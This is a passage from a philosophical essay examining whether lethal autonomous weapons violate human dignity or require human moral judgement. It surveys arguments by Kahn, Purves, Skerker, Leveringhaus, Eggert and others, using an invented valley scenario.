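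Ozlem Ulgen (2016), whose argument Sharkey also summarises, draws on Kant. Ulgen argues that people who use autonomous weapons deny their targets' equality by exposing them to more physical danger while facing none themselves. On this view, using the weapons also weakens the duty not to harm others and treats human beings as disposable things rather than as ends with value and reason of their own. Ulgen adds that the weapons can increase suffering and humiliation, and mentions Hellfire missiles, some of which burn their victims' bodies. But remote pilots have fired Hellfire missiles for years without facing physical danger. Of these charges, only the one about disposable things seems as if it might be specific to autonomous weapons.

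Critics usually support that charge by describing the information the machine uses. In the valley, that might be a warm upright shape, a walking pace and a long rigid object at shoulder height. Nothing in the machine represents the man as someone with a life to lose. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer say that the victim has become a data point in an automated killing machinery. Michael Haiden, in *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025), quotes Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who locate the wrong in the process of targeting rather than in its physical effect. They argue that the machine turns a person into something less than a human being because it cannot weigh his moral worth.

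Handling someone as data is not disrespectful in itself. Koch imagines a robot that removes an appendix with a better success rate than human surgeons. Like the weapon, it cannot recognize that there is a person in front of it, yet most people would presumably choose it. The operation is for the patient's benefit and the killing is not for the fighter's, but no other killing in war is for the benefit of the person killed either. Koch warns critics against resting their case on the reduction of people to data points, because other military systems do this too and consistency would require condemning them as well. Artillery may go further, since a crew that fires at a grid reference has no measurements of its victims, only a location. If it is disrespectful to treat people as a set of measurements, treating them as a location is hardly better.

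Leonard Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, asks readers to imagine that a university has bought a derelict building full of vermin that carry a lethal disease. Sending in an autonomous robot to kill them seems no worse than sending workers, and possibly much better. Many people who accept this would object to a robot that chose which human beings to kill, even if it were as accurate as a person. Kahn suggests that the thought behind the objection is that using the robot turns an act of war into pest control and so shows contempt for the enemy, though he does not claim that this thought is correct.

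His example shows that people care much less about how rats die than about how human beings die, but it doesn't show that a method fit for rats becomes contemptuous when used on people. Farmers also shoot rats with rifles, but a soldier who shoots a man with a rifle is not thereby treating him as a rat. Any contempt in sending the robot has to come from the attacker's reasons or from what people take the method to mean.

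Heyns also worried about the attacker's reasons. In a 2013 report that Haiden discusses, he suggested that people who can kill their enemies at the press of a button may come to think of them as vermin. Haiden replies that this is speculative. He adds that a government could guard against it by counting and evaluating the deaths and making whoever launched the weapon justify them. This remedy may be optimistic, because governments at war have not always been willing to count enemy dead. But Haiden is right that the worry is about how AWS might change their users over time, so it would give the 91 in the valley no complaint against an officer who thought of them as people throughout.

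### Nobody to plead with

A man facing a rifle can try to appeal to the person holding it. Haiden doubts that facing a machine has to be worse in this respect. A machine that held its fire whenever people threw down their weapons would be more predictable than human captors, who sometimes torture or kill those who surrender to them. He also thinks surrendering to a machine need not feel degrading, since the person would only be doing what makes it stop firing.

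This answer works for people who surrender, since a machine that perfectly distinguished lawful targets from everyone else would spare all of them. But it doesn't address lawful targets whom a soldier might have spared anyway. A frightened eighteen-year-old conscript running back towards his own lines with his rifle in his hand has no legal right to mercy, but he loses the chance of it when a machine replaces the soldier, however accurate the machine is.

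The loss is real, but a shell, a missile or a bomb dropped from 9,000 metres doesn't give him that chance either. The complaint applies as much to an officer who withdraws the riflemen and calls in artillery as to a machine that replaces a rifleman or a drone pilot who has a good camera.

### Civilians who live under the weapons

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016) accepts that autonomous weapons are dangerous but objects to what he calls "inflationary" uses of the word "dignity". As Sharkey sets out his view, some writers apply it to the whole human species when it belongs to individuals. Some equate it with all of morality, so that every wrong becomes a violation of dignity and the charge loses its special weight. Others use it only to express revulsion. Birnbacher proposes a short, tentative list of what dignity does protect:

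- freedom from severe humiliation and public contempt
- a minimum of freedom to act and decide
- help in severe need
- a minimum quality of life, with relief from suffering
- not being a mere means to other people's ends, without consent and with severe harm or a risk of it.

On this account, he finds that civilians are the most likely victims. Soldiers know what war involves and may be able to opt out of it, while civilians often cannot leave. He denies that being threatened by a machine is demeaning in itself. But a weapon that only one side has, that behaves unpredictably, and that may mistake a farmer for a fighter could cause such dread that living under it would violate dignity much as torture does. Sharkey extends the point with Martha Nussbaum's list of the capabilities a dignified life requires, including freedom of movement and emotional development that is not blighted by fear.

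Perišić replies that if dignity is the worth of every human being, soldiers have as much of it as civilians, and that they are the weaker party against machines. Birnbacher's reason for setting soldiers aside is also rather weak where armies use conscription. On his objection about the species, Sharkey notes the reply that each decision to delegate a killing to a machine could violate the dignity of the particular person who dies, without any appeal to humanity as a whole.

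The argument from dread is probably the best supported of the dignity arguments, because dread is a recognisable harm. But much of the dread comes from the weapon's mistakes. If the villagers in the valley knew that the machine never struck a civilian, and trusted it, they would have less to fear from it than from a human crew. They might well not trust it, and a government that terrified them would seriously harm them even if nobody was hit. Terrifying them with circling drones or nightly shelling would also do them serious harm, as Birnbacher accepts for drones and remotely controlled missiles.

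### Soldiers and societies that delegate

Heyns thought that the attacker's own dignity suffers because she gives up the chance to act as a moral person. Rosert and Sauer extend this to a whole society. They argue that modern war already costs many democracies little money and causes them little political trouble, and that if no soldier bears the psychological burden of killing either, a society may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. Koch thinks that people who outsource such decisions risk acting without dignity themselves, and that this should at least lead them to limit their use of the weapons.

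Haiden replies that launching an AWS is still a moral decision, just as a general who orders an offensive from a distant headquarters is still a moral agent. The reply seems right about the officer in the valley, who has to decide whether to attack, where, and with what. It is less convincing when software plans a whole campaign and people give only one broad order.

The claim that soldiers should carry a burden of guilt so that their society stays humane is also awkward. Some of them come home badly damaged by that guilt, and a person who thinks that nobody may use others merely as a means should at least hesitate before assigning soldiers that role. Even if delegating killing to machines does corrupt the people who do it, they wrong themselves and perhaps those they will fight later, so the corruption is not a reason to call the death of a man the machine kills today undignified.

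### Resting a ban on dignity instead of distinction

Campaigners helped win treaties against anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 by presenting them as weapons that kill civilians indiscriminately. Opponents of autonomous weapons adopted the same approach. Rosert and Sauer share the concern for civilians but think it is the wrong foundation for a ban. Focusing on civilians suggests that attacking soldiers with autonomous weapons would be acceptable as long as no civilians were harmed. It also draws campaigners into disputes about future technology, and it could lead to restrictions rather than a ban, such as confining the weapons to the high seas or to marked zones without civilians. Rosert and Sauer would lead with the claim that only humans should make life and death decisions on the battlefield. They argue that soldiers have dignity too, and that no advance in software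 would make the claim out of date.

Rosert and Sauer are right that someone who objects to the 91 deaths needs an argument of this kind, since those deaths did not violate the principle of distinction. No test result could refute the argument from dignity, but that durability is a merit only if the argument is sound, which depends entirely on the reasoning that leads from human worth to a human decision-maker. Rosert and Sauer offer some of that reasoning in answer to the objection that a dead man is dead, whatever killed him. They quote Asaro's view that deaths without a meaningful decision to use violence are themselves meaningless and arbitrary. This is hard to accept for the deaths in the valley, which were far less arbitrary than those caused by a shell that happens to land at one end of a trench and not the other. Each of the 91 died because he was fighting, while men near him who had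 surrendered lived.

Critics often say that dignity is too vague to support a treaty. Rosert and Sauer answer that the law of war already relies on vague ideas, such as proportionality, unnecessary suffering and who counts as a civilian. This answer only partly succeeds. A family asleep at home are plainly civilians, and the disputes are about people on the edges of the category, whereas the dispute about dignity is over the central case. As Perišić observes, people can agree that dignity means intrinsic worth and still disagree about whether someone has infringed it.

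The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a different difficulty in The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018). Armies will probably prefer weapons that can run either autonomously or under remote control. When an aircraft of this kind kills someone, only its operators will know which mode it was in, so everyone else will have to say that the victim's dignity may or may not have suffered. Baker grants that a peeping Tom violates someone's privacy even if nobody finds out, but he thinks invisible wrongs are a strange basis for regulating war, where the rules are almost entirely about physical harm. Rosert and Sauer reply to the charge of awkwardness by defending dignity against the complaint that it is vague, which does not address this point.

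If no one can tell that a machine selected the target, this weakens arguments from some senses of dignity more than others. It is hard to see how an autonomous strike humiliates a man if neither he nor anyone watching could tell it from a pilot's. Being treated as an object doesn't depend on someone noticing in the same way. Haiden gives the examples of desecrating a corpse and deceiving a spouse who never learns of it.

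Baker also points out that dignity in this sense is a fairly recent and largely Western idea, and that Chinese submissions to the UN's expert group repeated essentially all the objections on an ICRC list except the one about dignity. Thomas Chengeta's *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* (2016) partly answers this. Chengeta defines humanity and dignity through *ubuntu*, a southern African idea that people are human through their relations with others, and concludes that giving robots power over life and death is an affront to dignity. The objection therefore need not be Kantian, but anyone who makes it on either basis has to explain why killing with a robot offends against human relations when killing with a howitzer does not.

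### Whether autonomous weapons are a special case

Pop argues that if dignity comes from people's ability to make their own choices, then killing a person against his will with an autonomous weapon is incompatible with his dignity, because it destroys that ability. But the same is true of missiles, air strikes and ordinary guns, and she has found no explanation of why autonomous weapons should be worse. A Kantian might reply that the wrong lies in acting on a principle that ignores a person's worth, not in the damage to his agency. That correction seems fair, but it doesn't rescue the argument, because an officer may launch the machine on the same principle on which she would order a barrage, namely that these people are fighting and she has to stop them.

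Pop also considers the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's account of dignity as a rank, in which societies now try to give everyone something like the deference they once gave only to nobles. On this view, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. Pop objects that people would then suffer an indignity whenever an animal or a virus killed them, and that defenders of this view would have to explain why an intelligent machine must rank below a human being. Her virus example is not decisive, because an insult has to come from someone and nobody sent the virus. But people do kill each other with bullets, which rank even lower than viruses. The insult must therefore lie in letting a lower thing decide who dies, not just in letting it do the killing.

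Under Kahn's general test, anyone who wants to prohibit AWS on grounds of dignity must find a property that all AWS have, that nothing else has, and that is always inconsistent with dignity. Danger to only one side, dread among civilians and the absence of anyone to plead with fail the test because other weapons share them. Selecting a victim whom no person has chosen comes much closer to passing, since it is part of the definition of an AWS. But nobody has shown that it always violates dignity, which is the claim in dispute.

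The demand that the dignity objection apply only to AWS is stricter than it needs to be, because someone who condemns AWS could accept that mines offend dignity too. The existence of other ways to degrade a prisoner does not justify torture. Sharkey reasons similarly and concludes that AWS are against human dignity but are not unique in this, so campaigners should use several arguments and give most weight to what the machines cannot do. Her conclusion is consistent, but it concedes a lot, since a government that keeps its artillery and drones can agree with her about dignity and carry on as before. Kahn's test is fair when applied to anyone who wants dignity to rule out autonomous weapons but no others.

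Kahn also argues that dignity can count in favour of using an AWS. He imagines an officer who must capture a point in a just war. She expects that the only available soldiers would attack civilians, and she has advanced machines that would be much less likely to. Kahn thinks she may use the machines. He thinks she must use them if capturing the point would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of other civilians, even if a better company of soldiers is available, provided the machines are still more discriminating. He allows that using the machines might show contempt for enemy soldiers. But he holds that protecting civilians is a matter of basic dignity, the kind that torture and slavery violate, while avoiding contempt for combatants concerns a less urgent kind.

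This is a strong argument against an absolute ban, provided that such machines come to exist. In 2022, Kahn doubted that AWS would outperform well-trained soldiers in more than a few settings, if any. The argument does little to settle whether the machines wrong the people they target because, like Jenkins and Purves's argument, it depends on the civilians whom human soldiers would have hit. It would have no force if the human crew were equally perfect, and Kahn accepts that using the machine would then be wrong if the contempt is real.

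### Whether the killer must be conscious

Haiden thinks critics who complain that machines are mindless, or cannot value life, have misdescribed their own objection. Engineers might build a machine that pursued complex goals and made protecting human life the highest of them. It might risk its own destruction to avoid killing anyone, and give more weight to human life than an exhausted soldier does. If it would still be wrong to let that machine kill, Haiden suggests, the reason must be that it is not conscious. Because it has no experiences, it cannot recognise another being with a point of view, so even if it gave high priority to preserving a man, it would treat him only as an object.

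Koch reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that the least a killer owes her victim is to know that she is killing a human being. A machine without consciousness cannot know this, and he says that for such a machine, killing a person is no different from moving a pile of stones or potatoes. He admits that the argument rests on intuition and is probably shaky.

The crew is conscious and the machine is not, but it is less clear that this difference matters for dignity. Dogs are conscious, and an army that released trained dogs to choose and kill enemy soldiers would hardly show those soldiers more respect than one that sent robots. So the killer needs something more than consciousness, such as an understanding of what a human life is. The officer who launches the machine has that understanding, and she knows that she is killing human beings, just as a gunner does when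 he fires at a map reference. Such knowledge satisfies Koch's minimum in both cases or, if someone must be aware of the particular man at the moment he dies, in neither.

Haiden concludes that the leading arguments do not show that killing by machine necessarily violates dignity. He compares killing by machine to a newspaper sending a critic with no feeling for music to review a pianist. The newspaper has arguably slighted the pianist, but the pianist might be pleased if the critic is widely read and will help his career. Haiden thinks people have to settle how they express respect for conscious beings before they can say whether using these weapons fails to express it.

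### The perfect machine and the howitzer

In an invented case, thirty fighters are dug in on a ridge with no civilians nearby, and an officer can either shell the ridge or send a perfect AWS. Shelling may also kill two wounded men who are already out of the fight, because shells, like missiles, hit people regardless of who they are or what they are doing. The AWS would spare them. The objections to the AWS about data, pleading, fear and unequal risk all count at least as heavily against the shelling.

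One objection applies to autonomous weapons but not to artillery. When a commander shells a ridge, a person decides where the shells will fall, and no device selects who on the ridge will die. An autonomous weapon does make that selection, and a critic can argue that people must never hand it over to a machine. But this objection has a rather strange implication. If engineers removed the selection function, so that the machine killed everyone on the ridge, the objection would no longer apply, yet the two wounded men the machine would have spared would die. It is difficult to believe that respect for the people on the ridge favours a weapon that does not distinguish between them.

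Perišić ends with the rule that a human should always be able to approve or reject a targeting decision, whoever or whatever selected the target. How much this requires depends on what counts as one decision. If approving an attack on the ridge is enough, the officer approved the machine's attack when she launched it. If somebody must approve each of the thirty targets, both the machine's attack and the shelling break the rule.

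A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. Suppose the officer has a drone with a good camera and a pilot with time to watch each man before firing. If she switches the drone to autonomous mode to save the pilot's wages, she withholds from thirty people consideration she could easily have given them. That might be disrespectful even if the machine makes no mistakes. On this version, artillery isn't wrong in itself, because often nobody could watch the people being shelled without running great risks, but shelling them merely for convenience would be wrong. The argument cannot support an absolute ban, and it would be outweighed whenever the pilot was likely to hit civilians whom the machine would spare. It also assumes that the pilot's attention is worth something to the man she is watching, even when she reaches the same decision as the machine.

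## The argument that a person must judge whether to kill

The pilot's attention may have value for the man she is watching because she is judging whether to kill him. Militaries often divide an engagement into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In much current weaponry, as Riesen points out on the Blog of the APA, machines handle every step except deciding whom to target. Several philosophers think people must keep that decision because deciding to kill someone requires moral judgement, and a machine could reach the same verdict without exercising any. Their argument does not rely on people making the decision more accurately than machines.

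### Whether moral judgement follows rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted objections that no advance in technology could answer and that would not also condemn driverless cars. Their first argument, as John Danaher reconstructs it in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), is that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could reduce moral judgement to an exhaustive list of principles, which nobody can do. Purves and his co-authors rely here on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. They leave open whether judgement consists of practical wisdom, conscious experience, or the ability to adjust principles and verdicts on particular cases until the two fit together,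 but they think a programmed machine will have none of these.

Danaher objects that engineers need not write the principles down. A machine might infer its own from a large set of examples, or someone might copy the workings of a human brain. The point about examples has grown stronger since 2015, because engineers now usually build recognition software by training it on examples. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, still holds that autonomous weapons cannot be full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. Someone who agrees could say that a trained system is also a fixed procedure, though one that nobody can read. But the claim that no procedure of any kind could match good judgement is much bolder than the claim that nobody could write the rules out.

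Purves and colleagues say that their claims, if correct, hold for every future machine. But the claim about rules seems to be about accuracy. If no procedure can fully capture moral judgement, a machine will get some cases wrong, perhaps the hard proportionality problems in a crowded city. A short list of rules might be enough on a plain with only tanks on it. In the perfect-discrimination case, the machine has already hit the right people, so the objection has to be that it did so in the wrong way.

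### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues therefore also argue that a machine that always gave the right answer would still not act for the right reasons. On one common account, a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together move her to act. On another, she acts for a reason when she takes some fact to count in favour of what she does. Both accounts seem to require a mind, and probably a conscious one. The perfect machine strikes 91 men in the valley who are fighting. Their fighting explains why it strikes, much as the weight of a foot explains why a mine goes off, but it is not the machine's reason for striking.

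Purves and colleagues argue that reasons matter by describing a racist who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country is justly at war with a state where most people are of that ethnicity, so he enlists. He kills only enemy combatants and follows the rules, but he kills out of hatred. This seems badly wrong even though every victim is a lawful target. They also describe a sociopath who obeys the rules of war but gives no weight to the harm he does. They trace the concern with a soldier's motives back to Augustine. One objection is that soldiers act for the state, so their private motives are irrelevant. Purves and colleagues reply that people care about a police officer's motives even when he is doing his job.

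The sociopath is the closer match for the machine, because the racist acts for a terrible reason and the machine acts for none. The racist's victim can complain that he was killed out of hatred for his people, a complaint that the machine's victims lack. In later work with Michael Skerker, Purves and Jenkins accepted that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about motives would be a reason to replace them with machines. Young goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), arguing that if only reasons count, a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably act for the right one, and only an ideal soldier would be better than the weapon.

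It is also unclear who does wrong when the machine kills. The machine does not act for reasons, so it can no more do wrong than an avalanche can. The wrong must lie in the decision to deploy it. In the racist's case, the decision to send him can be judged separately from his killings. His recruiters were not to blame if they knew nothing about his hatred, but if they knew and had other volunteers, they should not have sent him. Purves and colleagues add that it is worse for an army to adopt a policy of deploying sociopaths than to fail to screen out a few.

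That seems right, but for ordinary reasons. The racist may start killing prisoners when nobody is watching, and the sociopath has no conscience to stop him. If the sociopath were certain never to break a rule, it would be less obvious that an officer wronged the enemy by sending him. She has a good reason for the attack, and her weapon does not need to act for that reason, just as an artillery shell does not.

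Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a shell, chooses whom to kill. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that their argument counts against a mine that could tell combatants from civilians but not against an ordinary mine, which makes no such choice. They add that the objection must be weighed against other considerations, including the civilians whom the more selective mine would spare.

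They do not defend an absolute ban, so much depends on how much weight the objection carries. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, using the soldier would mean fifteen more wrongful strikes, and it is hard to believe that his better reasons justify them. If the soldier and the machine were equally accurate, the objection would favour the soldier even if it carried only a little weight.

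Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, challenges objections to autonomous weapons based on reasons, respect or responsibility. He imagines states that agree to fight only with machines, in a zone without civilians, and to accept the result as they would a duel between champions. No human being is hurt, yet Madock thinks these objections would still imply that the war is wrong. He seems mistaken about the objection based on reasons, because Purves and colleagues object to machines making life-and-death decisions, and the machines in Madock's war make none. His example does show that autonomy in a weapon is not wrong in itself, but Purves and colleagues had not claimed that it was.

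### Whether soldiers permit only human beings to attack them

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), shift the question from whether the attacker acts for good reasons to whether the attacker is the kind of being that could. They start from the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other, whichever side is in the right, and explain it as an exchange of rights. A claim-right is a person's right that others not treat them in a certain way. Someone who cedes one permits another person to do what would otherwise violate it.

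Their model is policing. Residents of a decent state cede to the police a claim against being arrested, as long as the police follow due process, because the police could not otherwise protect anyone. A tourist cedes the same claim to foreign police. Skerker and colleagues extend this to war in roughly these steps:

1. Everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones, because these protect other people's rights.
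2. In war, a soldier meets this duty by ceding to enemy soldiers her claim against being attacked, provided that they follow military norms and serve a basically just state. They cede the same claim to her.
3. Only a being that can have duties can hold the resulting permission.
4. Such a being must have important interests of its own, understand moral rules as more than the rules of a game, and appreciate the value of a human life.
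5. An AWS cannot do this, because it has no projects to care about and no sense that it will die.
6. So no soldier has ceded her claim to an AWS.
7. An officer's own permission to attack does not include passing the task to something that could not hold the permission.
8. So an officer who sends an AWS against enemy soldiers violates their rights.

Skerker and colleagues support step 7 with examples from civilian life. A client lets her accountant see her financial records, but this does not entitle him to send them to another firm. A business executive cannot hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. They conclude that every human target of an AWS is illegitimate, so a machine that killed only lawful targets would still violate the rights of all 91 men in the valley. The officer who fires a long-range missile keeps her permission, because she does the targeting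 and can grapple with what she has done even if she never sees the results.

On this account, the capacity to act for moral reasons is what counts, whether or not the soldier uses it. This addresses the problem of soldiers' bad motives, since even a cruel soldier usually has this capacity and a machine does not. But the racist presumably has it too, and he follows the rules, so the account no longer explains what seemed so wrong about him. It is also unclear why the man he shoots should care that the racist had a capacity he did not use.

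Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that soldiers do not make this agreement in any ordinary sense. Enlisting is not express consent to attack, they say, but soldiers "can be modeled as" ceding the claim. A defender of this argument then has to explain why the imaginary agreement has these terms. Suppose that recruits from two armies met before a war to settle how they might attack each other. They might insist on human attackers, or they might prefer machines that never shoot a surrendering soldier, especially if using machines meant that fewer of the recruits had to fight. Skerker and colleagues hold that military norms should balance each army's aims against the suffering it causes, and such machines might do well by that standard.

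They would reply that the recruits' preferences are irrelevant, because nobody can cede a right to a toaster or a power drill. That is true, but nobody can cede a right to a rifle either. The recruits could instead give permission to the enemy officer and agree that it covered her use of the machine. Whether that is possible depends on step 7, and the story about ceding rights does not settle it.

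Conscripts pose a further problem because they have not chosen to be soldiers. Skerker and colleagues confine their account to volunteers and leave aside what they call a more complex argument about everyone else. If a conscript has therefore ceded nothing, a human soldier who shoots him also violates his rights, so the violation is not specific to machines. If he has ceded the claim anyway, because everyone must support just institutions, then volunteering was never essential. Their treatment of civilians suggests the second view, since they think civilians, who have not enlisted, cede some of their protection against dying as a side effect of a proportionate attack. The agreement then looks like a duty that people have whether or not they accept it, and it is harder to see why its terms should reflect how soldiers feel about robots.

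One could also explain the permission to kill without any exchange. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, contrasts theories based on the attacker's intentions with theories based on the moral status of the person under attack. On the second kind, a person who is responsible for an unjust threat may lose his claim against attack, and he then has no obvious claim that only a human being may stop him. Skerker and colleagues accept that their account is controversial. They want to state precisely an aversion that soldiers and others already feel, not to convert sceptics. They may succeed, but a good explanation of why soldiers would feel wronged does not establish that they would be wronged.

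### Whether the officer has delegated anything

MacIntosh (2017) thinks that sending a robot into battle is ethically much like sending a soldier. In both cases a commander relies on an agent she does not directly control, and law and morality already have ways of dealing with that. Skerker and colleagues can reply that the soldier holds a permission of his own and the robot does not. But if the robot differs from a soldier so much that it cannot hold a permission, it may be similar enough to a gun that it does not need one.

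Skerker and colleagues consider an objection in the form of a dilemma. If the machine is too simple to follow the moral rules of war, it is only the officer's means of killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, perhaps it is a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their claims to it. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple machines. They answer the point about sophisticated ones by noting that soldiers break the rules through three kinds of mistake: they get the facts wrong, for instance by taking a camera for a gun; they judge the facts wrongly; or they judge rightly but react too late or miss. A machine that made far fewer errors of fact and execution could follow the rules at least as well as soldiers do without being a moral agent.

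This answers half of the dilemma. It shows that a machine could perform well without moral judgement, but not that an officer who uses such a machine is delegating her killing to it rather than using a tool. The distinction between simple and sophisticated machines also produces the same odd result as the ridge case. Presumably the officer would not violate the fighters' rights by sending a weapon that attacked any warm upright shape, but would violate them by sending one that engineers had improved until it spared the wounded.

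Skerker and colleagues also say that an army would wrong its enemies by deploying trained dogs, children or sadistic killers, since none of these can bear the relevant duties. Most people would agree about all three, but perhaps for other reasons. Sending children wrongs the children, and sadists are likely to torture people. The dogs are the best test, and releasing them does seem vile, but being torn apart by a dog is also a horrible way to die. A cleaner example would be a dog that only had to press a button to fire a rifle. That seems more absurd than vile, and an intuition about such a strange case is weak support for a principle.

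### Mercy and cruelty

A person who is permitted to kill someone can still decide not to. Leveringhaus bases his Argument from Human Agency on this ability. Soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even when ordered to, whereas an unsupervised machine will attack once it has selected a target. Removing people from the moment of attack therefore makes it impossible to revise the decision to kill. Leveringhaus argues that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and that pity or mercy can be a good reason to hold back, but he does not claim that the target has a right to be spared.

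This argument fits the 91 better than one about rights, because it doesn't require showing that they still had a right not to be attacked. In his essay in The Strategy Bridge, Anthony Pfaff compares the machine with an automated judge. It might weigh more evidence than a human judge could, but it could not put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. A human judge can also discover during the trial that something nobody had listed beforehand matters, and Pfaff thinks this leaves room for mercy.

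Some mercy could be written into orders. An officer might instruct the machine not to attack anyone running away or asleep, even though the law would allow it. The frightened conscript running back to his lines would then survive, and he might not care whether a soldier's pity or an officer's order had saved him. But an order cannot cover reasons that nobody foresaw. A soldier might lower her rifle because a man stops to pull a comrade out of the mud, or because he is holding a photograph. McDowell's doubts about codes are more convincing here than they were about target discrimination, because the law defines who is a lawful target, but there is no such code for whom it would be good to spare.

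The same freedom lets people be cruel. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* stresses the war crimes that troops admitted to in the American survey Arkin used. Suppose a human crew goes into the valley in place of the perfect machine. Out of pity, they let six of the 91 go. In revenge for a dead friend, they kill two of the four men who are out of the fight. The crew kill 87 people and the machine would have killed 91, so a simple count favours the crew. But the crew murdered two men, and the six they let go had no right to be spared. Most people who take rights seriously would not accept two murders in exchange for six acts of mercy.

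The figures are invented, and the crew would look better if we assumed fewer murders. A crew that was merciful and never cruel would be better than the machine, but no army knows how to recruit one. Mercy can also do harm. The six may fight again the next day and kill people who had no say in sparing them. Soldiers may also find it easier to pity men who look like their brothers, in which case the chance of mercy depends on what a man looks like. Mercy still has value, but these problems make it a poor thing to guarantee.

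Pfaff ultimately allows autonomous weapons. He borrows the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's principle that if following a rule is sometimes to a person's advantage and never to his disadvantage, those who follow it can be said to act for his sake. Pfaff suggests that more precise machines would satisfy this principle because they would put nobody at greater risk. But the six men whom the crew would have spared are worse off if the machine goes instead. The principle could still apply before the battle, when nobody knows who will meet a merciful soldier and who will meet a vengeful one, provided that the machine lowers everyone's risk. In this valley, it would raise the overall risk to lawful targets and lower the risk to men who had surrendered.

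Leveringhaus does not think his argument rules out autonomous weapons. He accepts that bomber crews at 15,000 feet over Kosovo also had little chance to show mercy, though someone still had to decide to release each bomb. Because the machine violates no duty to the combatants it kills, he allows that using it could be justified if it saved enough lives, but he insists that something is lost and that the gain must be high. His argument also does not show that a human must decide before every attack. A supervisor who watched the machine and could stop it would preserve some chance of mercy, though Leveringhaus admits that in practice this chance might be vanishingly small.

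### Handing harm to something without duties

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) argues that autonomous weapons and driverless cars can act with considerable independence and yet have no duties. This is puzzling because philosophers usually hold that someone violates a right only by breaching a duty. If a machine kills an innocent person and no human has breached a duty, it is hard to say how anyone violated the victim's right to life.

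Eggert finds the obvious responses unsatisfying. One could treat the death as bad luck, like a death in a landslide, but then the victim's right seems to count for nothing. One could follow Judith Thomson, who thought that rights violations do not require a responsible agent, but critics reply that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate a right. Or engineers could program the machine to act as if it had duties. Eggert compares this with someone in a closed room who answers moral questions by looking them up in a rulebook. The person could answer correctly without understanding why the answers mattered.

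The room lacks what Eggert calls moral receptiveness, which includes the ability to recognise moral considerations, the ability to reason about how they bear on a new situation, and the desire to get the decision right. Someone with this desire finds some choices hard, as Eggert thinks they should. She argues that people have a duty to each other to entrust moral judgements only to agents that can want to do the right thing. She suggests that this is why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge. She grants that many human beings fall short too, and concludes that they should not make such decisions either.

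Eggert's duty falls on whoever deploys the machine, which settles where the wrong lies, the question raised by the example of the racist soldier. The duty also does not require an agreement between soldiers. It is less clear that it protects the 91, because her puzzle about rights concerns innocent people and excludes those who have made themselves liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat in war. She leaves open when moral receptiveness matters, but thinks it probably matters most where a decision about justice is at stake or where someone must sacrifice innocent people. It would not matter for sorting recycling. Choosing which of several tank crews to attack on an empty plain is much graver than sorting recycling, but if all the crews are liable and no civilian is near, there may be little left to judge once the officer has decided to attack.

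She also argues that machines should follow stricter rules than soldiers, because fear, pressure and ignorance can partly excuse a soldier who kills someone innocent, while a robot cannot have an excuse. This is right about excuses, but it does not seem to show that the rules differ. A soldier needs an excuse only because she did something impermissible, so the same prohibition may apply to both the machine and the soldier, even though only the soldier can be blamed or forgiven.

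Her last worry is more troubling. Many philosophers distinguish a bomber who destroys a weapons factory, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, from one who kills civilians to terrorise the enemy. If part of what is wrong with terror bombing is the bomber's aim, a machine that does the same thing without an aim might seem to do nothing wrong. Handing the act to a machine would then make it permissible, which is absurd. The natural way to avoid this is to look at the aim of the person who sent the machine. If the sender meant to terrorise civilians, the attack is terror bombing. But if the sender's aim can make the machine's attack wrong, it is difficult to deny that the sender's aim can also count when it is to stop people who are fighting.

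### Machines that could judge

All these arguments assume that the machine has no moral judgement. Purves and colleagues concede that one might conceivably have it. Skerker and colleagues do not find it credible that a machine could value its own existence and recognise that other people value theirs, partly because they doubt that it could feel anything. Eggert doubted in 2023 that a system trained on examples could learn why it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, but not to push someone in front of it. Language models now explain that difference fluently, which weakens this doubt. But Eggert also considers it essential that the system care about the difference, and a fluent explanation does not show that anything in the model does.

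*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, treats moral agency as an engineering problem. Military robots will sometimes make mistakes, so it would be useful if they could recognise when people blamed them and respond appropriately. A robot that corrected itself after being blamed would resemble a responsible soldier in that respect, but it could do so without any sense of having done wrong, just as it could follow the rulebook in Eggert's room without understanding it.

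If engineers built a machine that understood what it was doing and cared about doing right, it could act for the right reasons, soldiers could cede their claims to it, and it might show mercy. The objections in this section would mostly fail, and a rule that only human beings may judge whether to kill would need another defence. But the machine would also lack much of what makes autonomous weapons attractive to armies. It could refuse orders, and if it valued its own existence, an officer would have to ask what she owed it before sending it into the valley to spare her soldiers.

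It would also be hard to know whether anyone had built such a machine. An enemy soldier could see only what it did, and a good enough imitation would do the same things. If Skerker and colleagues are right, only the real one could have permission to kill him, but he could not tell which he was facing. He also cannot tell whether a human attacker has a conscience, but he can at least assume that most people do.

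## What human role would be enough

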